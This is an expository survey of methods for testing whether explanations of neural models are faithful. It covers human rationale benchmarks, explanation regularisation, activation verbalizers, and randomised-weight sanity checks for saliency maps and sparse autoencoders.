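Researchers use people's highlights in two ways. Some treat them as a gold standard for scoring the highlights a machine produces. Others test whether the model responds to the words people highlighted.

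*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures both how well a model's rationales match people's and how faithful they are to the model. The benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, including e-SNLI, CoS-E, film reviews and reports of clinical trials. One group of scores measures how much a model's highlights overlap with people's. DeYoung and colleagues call this a test of plausibility, since overlap can't establish whether the model relied on the highlighted words. For faithfulness, they use comprehensiveness (the confidence lost without the rationale, ideally large) and sufficiency (the confidence lost with only the rationale, ideally small).

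Suppose a classifier is 0.91 confident that a review is positive, 0.85 confident without the words a person marked, and 0.60 confident with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.06 and sufficiency 0.31. Both scores are poor, because removing the marked words barely lowers the confidence, while keeping only those words brings it close to 0.5. This could easily happen if someone marks one warm phrase in a review full of praise.

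DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare attribution methods. Attention's highlights matched human rationales better than LIME's did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, for example, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. Choosing between the two methods by agreement with human rationales would therefore usually have selected the one whose highlights mattered less to the model.

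### Deleting the words people marked

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied these tests to highlights made by people. They used six datasets and four kinds of model, ranging from logistic regression, which only weighs words, to RoBERTa, a language model that was then standard for such tasks. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four.

The human highlights were often a poor match for what the models responded to. Deleting them lowered RoBERTa's confidence by between 0.3 and 0.5 on average, and lowered the simpler models' confidence far less. Keeping only the highlights lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension set. On five of the six datasets, RoBERTa did worse with the highlights alone than logistic regression or a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) did. RoBERTa, the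 better model, therefore relied more than the simpler models on the highlighted words, but also on the rest of the text.

Individual examples show different ways a human rationale can fail to match what a model responds to. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only one. Deleting it changed the model's confidence by only 0.001, because the other insult was enough to support the prediction. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" down in the hypothesis. Deleting the two marked verbs lowered the model's confidence by 0.999, but keeping only the verbs lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned that the verbs conflict. Two verbs alone are also an unusual input for a model trained on sentences.

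A third case led them to correct the scores. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contains no attack, so the annotator had marked nothing. That empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient, because the model also answers "no attack" when it receives no text whatsoever. Carton and colleagues therefore measure the *null difference*, N, which is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on an empty one. They then rescale:

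normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / N

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is now better for both. If the classifier in the example above gives an empty text a 0.50 chance of being positive, N is 0.41, and the scores are 0.06 / 0.41 = 0.15 and 1 − 0.31 / 0.41 = 0.24. If it gave an empty text a 0.80 chance instead, N would be 0.11, and the same loss of 0.06 would be more than half of what the text contributed.

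After this correction, the rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than an empty text. An apparent gap between the two labels in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, mostly disappeared. Other differences between labels remained, so the model's default answer can't explain all of them. The scores also kept changing between rounds of training after accuracy had stabilized, which is a reason to distrust small differences between methods.

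A model can become less confident without becoming less accurate. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was more accurate with only the highlights than with the full text. Carton and colleagues also trained a new RoBERTa model on the highlights alone, and on three datasets it beat the model trained and tested on the full text. The words people highlighted are clearly informative about the label. But this is evidence about those words and a newly trained model, and the original model may have relied on other words.

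They use their last tool, the *fidelity curve*, to study the composition of a rationale. They delete a random 5% of the marked words, then 10%, and so on, and measure how fast each score gets worse.

| | Comprehensiveness falls fast | Comprehensiveness falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency worsens fast** | Brevity: each word counts by itself | Dependency: the words only work together |
| **Sufficiency worsens slowly** | Redundancy: the words repeat one another | Irrelevance: many of the words do nothing |

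Highlights in film reviews and Wikipedia comments were redundant, as one would expect when any of several insults will do. In e-SNLI and MultiRC the marked words depended on one another. (For FEVER both curves fell fast, which means brevity in this scheme, although the paper's text calls it irrelevance.)

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) makes sufficiency harder to interpret. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens measured it for people's highlights in four small language models. With the highlights alone, BERT was generally less confident, while ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, was generally more so. In most cases, the texts with the largest losses of confidence were more often classified correctly. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a small loss should mean that the highlights were informative. They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures the effect of the unmarked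 words, and they propose renaming it "contextual impact". Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because they track the probability of the correct label, which can fall far only if it starts high.

### Explanations written with a model in mind

Annotators for most of these datasets were justifying a label, but those for Adversarial NLI were trying to fool a model. Each received a text and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. When this worked, they explained why the label was correct and why they thought the model had failed. If people have any insight into models, these explanations should contain it.

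In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared these explanations with *integrated gradients*, an attribution method that adds up the gradient as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text. They turned each written explanation into word scores in three ways. The *hard* measure marks every input word that also occurs in the explanation, apart from words like "the". For the *soft* measure, they trained a second model that takes both the explanation and the sentences as input, then computed that model's integrated gradients. For the *expert* measure, three of the researchers read 60 explanations and marked the words the annotator seemed to have in mind.

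Alignment is the correlation between these scores and the model's, minus the correlation that comes from using an explanation of some other example. Without the subtraction, a model that always reacts to the same few common words could look as if it agreed with people. On the 60 examples, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on Adversarial NLI (%) | Hard | Soft | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 48.0 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
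| BERT, large | 49.2 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa, base | 50.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa, large | 55.4 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA, base | 52.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA, large | 58.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent network | 40.0 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The large version of each language model was more accurate than the base version but aligned less well on all three measures. The bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, hardly aligned at all, so smaller models don't always align better. Without that model, accuracy and alignment were unrelated on these examples. Over all the models' errors, however, the hard measure rose somewhat with accuracy. Alignment also didn't predict how well a model did on HANS, a test set built to catch crude shortcuts.

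These correlations are low, but the comparison is rough. It covers only examples the models got wrong. The annotators were describing the model they had just fooled, which wasn't necessarily one of these eight. Their explanations also mix reasons for the right answer with guesses about the wrong one, and Prasad and colleagues ignore whether a word pushed the model towards the right answer or away from it. The automatic measures are also weak substitutes for reading the explanations. Word scores from the hard measure correlated only 0.24 with the experts' scores, and those from the soft measure only 0.14.

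### Highlights from large language models

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how well the words highlighted to explain a model's answer matched those people chose and, separately, how faithful they were to the model. They tested seven- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all since superseded. They got some highlights by asking the model which words mattered and others from attribution methods. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highlighted words and counted how often the model's answer changed.

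At first this test told them almost nothing. Before any training on the task, the models gave nearly the same label to everything in e-SNLI, and even masking the whole input changed under 2% of the answers from Mistral and Llama 2. No highlight could have scored well. Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on each task, and the test began to work. On e-SNLI, the answer changed in this percentage of cases:

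| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named when asked | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Best attribution method | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Words people marked | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

The best evidence in favour of human rationales comes from a comparison across three models and three datasets. In eight of the nine cases, masking the words people highlighted changed the answer at least as often as masking the words chosen by the best method. This makes sense for natural language inference. If the premise has five children playing and the hypothesis has ten, the label depends on the numbers, so a model that has learned the task has to respond to them. People's highlights are therefore a good guess at which words a competent model responds to. However, masking doesn't show how the model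 uses those words. A model would change its answer whether it compares "five" with "ten" or treats any "ten" in a hypothesis as a sign of contradiction.

An explanation could still agree more with people's without being more faithful. Llama 3 also had to name the occupation of people in short medical biographies. When asked to explain its answers, it named words that overlapped much more with people's choices than the words picked by a gradient-based method (59.8 against 46.7 out of 100). But masking the words Llama 3 named changed slightly fewer answers (16.1% against 18.8%), a difference of only about three answers in roughly a hundred biographies.

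Fine-tuning also brought the gradient-based highlights closer to people's as accuracy rose. On FEVER, this correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, depending on the model. Fayyaz and colleagues followed each model as it learned a task from human labels, while Prasad and colleagues compared finished models with one another, so their findings don't contradict each other.

*From Plausible to Actionable* objects to any use of current faithfulness tests on language models' self-explanations. One reason is that a model's output can vary from run to run, so a single run shouldn't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Fayyaz and colleagues switched this variation off, which made their results repeatable but didn't answer the objection for models in ordinary use.

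### Why there is no answer key for a model's reasons

Human annotations can serve as the gold standard for a review's sentiment, which is a matter of human judgment, but not for what a network computed. A dataset also stores only one highlight for each text and label, even though the correct highlight also depends on the model.

The two invented classifiers from earlier both judge that "A boy is sleeping" contradicts "A boy kicks a ball across a field". One compares the sentences, and the other reacts to the word "sleeping" and ignores the premise. e-SNLI annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction, so the gold highlight might be "kicks" and "sleeping". For the keyword classifier, the true highlight is "sleeping" alone. That word is in the gold highlight (a precision of 1) but is only half of it (a recall of 0.5). The usual combined score, F1, is therefore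 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, while an attribution method that wrongly added "kicks" for the same classifier would score 1.

People already agree well about what to highlight. In ERASER, annotator agreement on six of the datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But annotators are agreeing about what supports the label, which is different from what a model responds to, so better annotators wouldn't make rationales match models more closely.

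Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that such a key is nearly contradictory, because anyone who had it wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg gave much the same reason for not relying on people's opinions. Keys do exist for models simple enough to read, such as logistic regression, where each feature adds its weight times its value to the log-odds of the answer. These products are the correct scores. But that key comes from the model, and a method that matches it may still fail on a large network. Researchers can also generate data from a known formula, but a model trained on the data may not have learned the formula.

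Without a key showing which words the model uses, a mismatch between people's highlights and an attribution method's could be due to either the model or the method, as Lyu and colleagues described. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the *blame problem*. It affects the results of Prasad and colleagues because the large models might use much the same words as the base models, and integrated gradients might just describe the large models less accurately. Prasad and colleagues chose integrated gradients for its mathematical properties and concede that researchers have not agreed on which method to use.

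Deletion tests need no attribution method, but they have the same problem. In Akhavan Rahnama's example, LIME highlights a bird's body in a photograph, and the network still answers "bird" after the body is blanked out. This could mean that LIME highlighted the wrong region, or that the network is unreliable on altered pictures. Retraining on the reduced inputs makes them less unusual for the network, but the test is then of a different network. Researchers can at least check the attribution method separately, for example by scrambling the model's weights and seeing whether the method's highlights change.

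For the same reason, a match is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method tends to pick out striking words, its explanations will match human rationales for almost any model.

### Training the model to use the words people mark

If people's reasons don't fit the model, one can try changing the model. *Explanation regularisation* adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L(label) + λ L(explanation)

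L(explanation) is the distance between an attribution method's scores and a person's highlight, and λ sets how much that distance counts. When the scores are attention weights, researchers call this kind of training *attention regularisation*. If someone marks "best" and "unpredictable" in the comedy review, the target might be a weight of 0.5 on each and 0 elsewhere, and training pushes the network's attention towards those weights. The model needs highlights only during training.

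Kamp and colleagues tried attention regularisation on 14 tasks, and it improved average scores on only six to eight of them, depending on the model. The best result was in argument recognition, where BERT's score rose by 14% on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 1% on familiar ones.

Even where accuracy improves, the model may not have started using the words people marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked this by training a sentiment classifier to match those words under one attribution method, then inspecting it with others. They guided either top-layer attention or *attention rollout*, which combines attention across all layers. They used DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, only for inspection. The scores below are the percentage chance that a method ranks a marked word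 above an unmarked one, so 50 is no better than guessing. In the "forced" versions, the researchers required the explanation penalty to be close to its minimum.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | F1 on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention, ordinary | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 95.1 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
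| Attention rollout, forced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 92.4 |

Guiding the top layer made its attention resemble people's but barely changed the other scores. This is possible because the lower layers have already mixed information between words. The top layer's activations at "best" can include information from the rest of the sentence, so a high attention weight there doesn't mean that the network relies on "best". The small gain on Yelp reviews is very unlikely to have come from using the words people chose.

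Judging by DecompX, pushing attention rollout towards the human highlights changed the whole network. The human rationales became more faithful to this model, but the model got worse at the task, both on the kind of review it was trained on and on new kinds. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one model, and only on sentiment, so the size of the drop in performance may well differ for other models and tasks.

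Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (*BERT, are you paying attention?*, EACL 2026) added a control that earlier work had lacked. They trained BERT and DeBERTa to attend to randomly chosen words, avoiding the ones people had marked where possible. This often helped as much as using the human highlights. They attribute the benefit to the extra penalty acting as noise, which stops a model from memorising a small training set. When they shuffled the labels so that a model could only memorise, ordinary models began to overfit after about 70 to 100 steps, while those trained with the penalty didn't.

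Human highlights did better than random words in one situation, when the training reviews contained a planted clue. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted the clue in up to three quarters of 500 film reviews by changing the punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. Swapping the clue shows directly whether a model depends on it, so this test needs no answer key. With the clue in 75% of reviews, BERT scored 1.00 on new reviews that had it, 0.55 on unaltered reviews, and 0.00 when the clue pointed the wrong way. Training on human highlights with one common form of the penalty raised the score on unaltered reviews to 0.83, compared with 0.57 for random words, but BERT still scored only 0.01 when the clue was reversed. DeBERTa improved more on the reversed clue. With a different form of the penalty, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human highlights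 and to 0.20 with random words. Under some other forms, human highlights had no clear advantage.

Regularisation can make human rationales match more closely what a model responds to, most clearly when the model would otherwise learn an obvious shortcut, but it doesn't do so reliably. Once attention weights have been trained to match human rationales, a human-looking heat map of those weights is no longer evidence that the model relies on the highlighted words. SHAP isn't a safe check either. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that SHAP's highlights moved no closer to people's after regularisation. However, SHAP also didn't show the model's reduced dependence on planted punctuation, which was clear from the test scores, so the first finding doesn't establish that the model was unchanged.

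## Controls that remove the model or scramble its weights

Even when a model's actual reasons are unknown, a researcher can check whether an explanation depends on the model. One control removes the model and looks at what the explainer produces without it. Another keeps the model but replaces its learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation is as good as before, its quality came from the input, information already in the explainer, or lenient scoring, rather than from anything the model had learned.

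Explainers trained only on annotators' text have no connection to the model's weights, and CAGE's explanations were much the same without the model's answer. Methods that read a model's activations or gradients do receive information about its weights, but only experiments can show whether that information reaches the explanation.

### Taking the activations away from a verbalizer

A *verbalizer* is a language model that turns another model's activations into text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers provide information from a model's internal states that one couldn't get by prompting that model.

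The two methods in the study both run the target model on a text, copy activations from one of its layers, and insert them into the verbalizer while it processes its own prompt.

*Patchscopes* copies the activation at a single token (a word or piece of a word), normally the last one. It inserts this activation into the verbalizer as the verbalizer processes and continues a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, this needs no training, because both models represent information in the same way. Otherwise, it needs a fitted conversion from the target's activations to the verbalizer's. The standard evaluation inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and accepts the result if any output contains the right answer. For Llama 3, that means 32 tries.

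*Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) copies the activations of all tokens at one layer and inserts them into the verbalizer's first layer. The verbalizer must first learn to read them by training on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations. It then gives one answer to each question.

Earlier work had tested both methods on simple facts. The target reads a text that mentions the United States, for example, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Other categories ask which country a food comes from, which position or sport an athlete plays, which company makes a product, and which constellation a star belongs to. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received no activations. They gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, and compared the average accuracy:

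| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral (8 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

This result counts against the test more than against the verbalizers. LIT doesn't see the text, so it must have got "United States" out of the activations somehow. But that is all it needed, since the verbalizer already has the fact about dollars in its own weights. A high score on these questions therefore can't support a claim about what the target has learned or how it used the text. (The averages hide some variation. With Llama 3, LIT beat the text-only baseline on athletes' sports by 0.84 to 0.76, and on their positions by 0.66 to 0.59.)

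Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the target's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, again with no activations. When the reconstruction used all the tokens' activations, this procedure averaged 0.64 across the six categories, the same as LIT. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were much poorer, and the best version averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with many tries, but about 0.1 when limited to one layer of the target and one insertion.

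A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering the question on its own. LIT's scores don't rule this out, but the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way.

### Giving the two models different facts

In the last experiment, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained the target on biographies of them and interviews with them. The verbalizer never saw these texts, so a correct answer about one of these people should have to come from the target's activations.

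They made three versions of the dataset, called PersonaQA. In the first, the facts fit what a person's name suggests, so a name that sounds Brazilian tends to go with Brazil. The second shuffles the facts among the people. In the third, both the names and the facts are made up. For country of origin, Llama 3's accuracy was:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
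| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer was guessing from the names. LIT scored 0.72 in the first version, but its score fell to almost nothing once the names stopped being a clue, although the target had learned its facts. Li and colleagues also found that the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled target matched the original, unshuffled facts better. Someone who had run only the first version might have taken the 0.72 as proof that LIT was reading the target's memory.

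Patchscopes still had some success on the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, since there are few common sports and Patchscopes gets many tries.

They then trained the verbalizer on the made-up people too, and ran it on two targets, one that had learned the same facts and one that had never seen them. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations would get nothing right about the second target. Averaged over the six attributes, the accuracies were:

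| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had never seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Guessing may account for part of these scores, because Li and colleagues limited each attribute to at most ten values. Even so, this is the most damaging of their results. The verbalizers described facts about as often when the target didn't have them as when it did, and needed only the name from the activations to do so.

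The zeros on the made-up facts are less conclusive. When the target processes only a person's name, its activations may not encode that person's favourite food, and then even a perfect verbalizer couldn't recover it. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, can help check this. In the experiment where both models had learned the facts, a simple probe averaged about 0.25, no better than LIT, so there was little information in the activations to read.

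Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded to this challenge while Li and colleagues' work was still a preprint. They trained verbalizers on a much broader mixture of about a million examples. Some asked about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked the verbalizer to predict the words just before or after those whose activations it received. They rebuilt the shuffled PersonaQA with 100 people and had the target read only "My name is" and the name. The verbalizer they used was trained on activations from the original model, before that model had learned about these people.

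For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without verbalizer training to about 14% with the full mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but its accuracy did not clearly depend on the training mixture. Karvonen and colleagues stress that the highest achievable score is unknown. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the facts may not be firmly present in the activations.

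The improvement suggests that some of the target's own knowledge reaches the verbalizer's answers. It could also arise because a trained verbalizer gives more answers of the right kind, such as an actual sport, and so guesses correctly more often by chance. The best control would be to feed the same verbalizer with activations from the original model, which was not trained on information about these people.

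Karvonen and colleagues have better evidence from models trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word without saying it. Their verbalizer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The word wasn't in the prompt, so recovering the prompt wouldn't have helped.

Li and colleagues suggest another test, which needs no invented people. Researchers would collect inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers, then check whether the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations. The test would also work for any other verbalizer, including natural-language autoencoders, whose descriptions must be good enough for another model to rebuild the activations from them.

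### Scrambling an image classifier

A method that computes its explanation from the model's gradient can't run without the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scrambled the model's weights instead of removing it. A *saliency map* is the set of scores an attribution method gives to the pixels of an image.

For example, in a linear model with two inputs, the gradient is the two weights. If the trained weights (3, −1) are replaced with (−0.2, 0.7), the gradient explanation changes from (3, −1) to (−0.2, 0.7). An explanation that stayed the same would be useless for finding out what had gone wrong in training.

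The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The researchers replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the block of layers before it, continuing back to the input and recomputing the saliency map at each of 17 steps. They also scrambled one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others. They repeated both tests with small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

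In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched over 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method gives the same map for a network trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses and for one trained with random diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

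They used several measures to compare two maps. The *rank correlation* measures how closely the maps agree on the order of pixels when sorted by score. They computed it both with and without the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. Two other measures compare local visual structure and the directions of edges.

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
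| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, dropping negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The gradient, or a sum of gradients, multiplied by the image | Signs changed, but the maps still looked right |

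For a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, guided backpropagation produced a map showing much the same bird even when every weight in the network was random. Its maps for the network trained on shuffled labels still highlighted the digits. The result for integrated gradients, in the last row of the table, is harder to interpret. After the top layers were randomized, the signed scores were unrelated to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. Prasad and colleagues used this method to compare models with people's explanations.

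Adebayo and colleagues found two reasons why a map can look right without the learned weights. First, some methods multiply the gradient by the input. A black background pixel is 0, so its product with any gradient is also 0, and the outline of a white digit stays visible whatever the network computes.

The second reason is the network's design. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are switched on. The same units are on throughout an even patch of sky, so the gradient is uniform there, but both change at the edge of a wing. The edge therefore shows up in the map even with random filters.

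One control replaces the network with an edge detector, a classic image-processing method that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training or classifier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, and it often fell on parts of the picture that seem relevant to the classification. An edge detector would therefore satisfy anyone who expects an explanation to outline the object in the picture.

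### Disputes over the scrambling test

Scrambling removes what a network has learned but leaves its architecture in place. Adebayo and colleagues point out that architecture alone contributes a lot to what a network can do. For example, people have used networks with random starting weights to remove noise from an image, with no training data other than the image itself. A map that survives scrambling might still describe what the architecture contributes. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a map for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which excludes debugging and most other uses of explanations.

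*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised a more serious objection by showing that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the images. This is likely because ordinary photographs tend to have one main object. A trained network should respond to that object, and an untrained one will often respond to it too, because it has the most edges. The saliency maps for the two networks can then agree even if the method describes both networks correctly.

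The revised test uses images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit, and another with the same architecture learns to name the shape. A good method should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and produce a visibly different map for a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so this kind of sanity check gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

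The original finding still stands. On single-object photographs, the images people usually want explained, guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture whether or not the network has been trained. But the failure no longer shows that the method ignores the weights in general. Another advantage of the revised test is that the researcher has a good idea of where the map should point, because the label depends on only one of the objects. A comparison with a random network can't provide this.

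The measure of similarity can also decide the result. Take an invented image of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and multiply it by the gradients of a trained and a scrambled network:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Map from the trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Map from the scrambled network | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

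If the signs are ignored, both maps put the pixels in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1 and the method fails the scrambling test completely. If the signs are kept, the pixel that counts most in favour of the answer in one map counts most against it in the other, so the correlation is −1 and the method passes easily. Researchers still get different results from different measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled an image classifier layer by layer and found more similarity with the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than with the rank correlation.

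*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating the scrambled network as a statistical baseline. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for those that would come out positive by chance.

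The paper reproduces the effect with BERT after replacing all its weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons is enough to rule out the correlations. Results that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give are harder to rule out, and doing so requires comparing the model with many scrambled copies of it. If the trained network's explanation scores higher than those of 99 scrambled copies, the usual calculation gives a p-value of 1/100.

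*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several baselines besides scrambling every weight: resetting a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a model from partway through training. If a result holds for the trained model but not for one halfway through training, that is evidence of something the model learned later, which full scrambling couldn't show.

### Readable features in random language models

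Researchers have applied the scrambling test to *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for finding out what a language model's activations represent. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A second language model then describes what the texts in which a feature is most active have in common, for instance "adjectives describing size".

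To score the description, researchers have a language model use it to predict which words in new texts activate the feature. The score is the chance that the language model ranks a word that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Many researchers have taken high scores as a sign that the autoencoder has found concepts used by the model being studied.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with untrained or randomized weights. One version had the model's weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. A third kept only the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at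 the input. As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers for every token, even when a token repeated.

For the largest Pythia, the scores of the trained and random models overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that the scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

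In one of the random models, a feature that was active on the word "small" was described as "adjectives describing size". That description is fair and helps to predict when the feature will be active. Another feature responded to "Stark", whether in Tony Stark or the town of Starkville. Its description was about people or entities with authority over something, which is nonsense.

A model with random weights processes a given word the same way each time it appears, so the word leaves a consistent trace in the activations that an autoencoder can find. The control had no such trace because its inputs changed each time. Heap and colleagues also show with small artificial networks that random layers can preserve this sort of structure in their input and may even sharpen it, but they do not establish which effect matters more in language models.

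Guided backpropagation failed because its map hardly changed when the weights changed. Here, by contrast, the description of "small" may be true of the random network, but it isn't evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

They also found a measure that does separate the two. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens:

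H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many words and still fitted their descriptions.

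*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high description scores for a GPT-2 with random weights, which supports the earlier warning about them. But its features didn't come back when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. They propose checking for such repeatability alongside the scores to help tell trained models from random ones.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a method that reads features from a model's raw activations without training an autoencoder, and random weights did much worse. It looked for 175 features in each model and counted those that reached a score of at least 0.75:

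| Model | Score, random weights | Score, trained weights | Features found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

A search without a list of features found only one candidate across the three random models, and it grouped "widely", "itched" and "installed". The scores above 0.5 come from similarities between embeddings that survive the random layers. The result probably differs from Heap and colleagues' because of the explainer. An autoencoder learns a lot itself, so it can build a detector for "small" from an untrained model's activations, while a method that learns nothing can't make up for what the network lacks.

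Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by scrambling the autoencoder and leaving the target model, Gemma 2, intact. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, such as its feature directions or the patterns that activate them, and let it learn the rest:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
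| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description scores | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines was only partly random, because each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). That leaves plenty of room for learning. But description scores also stayed high when the directions couldn't move at all.

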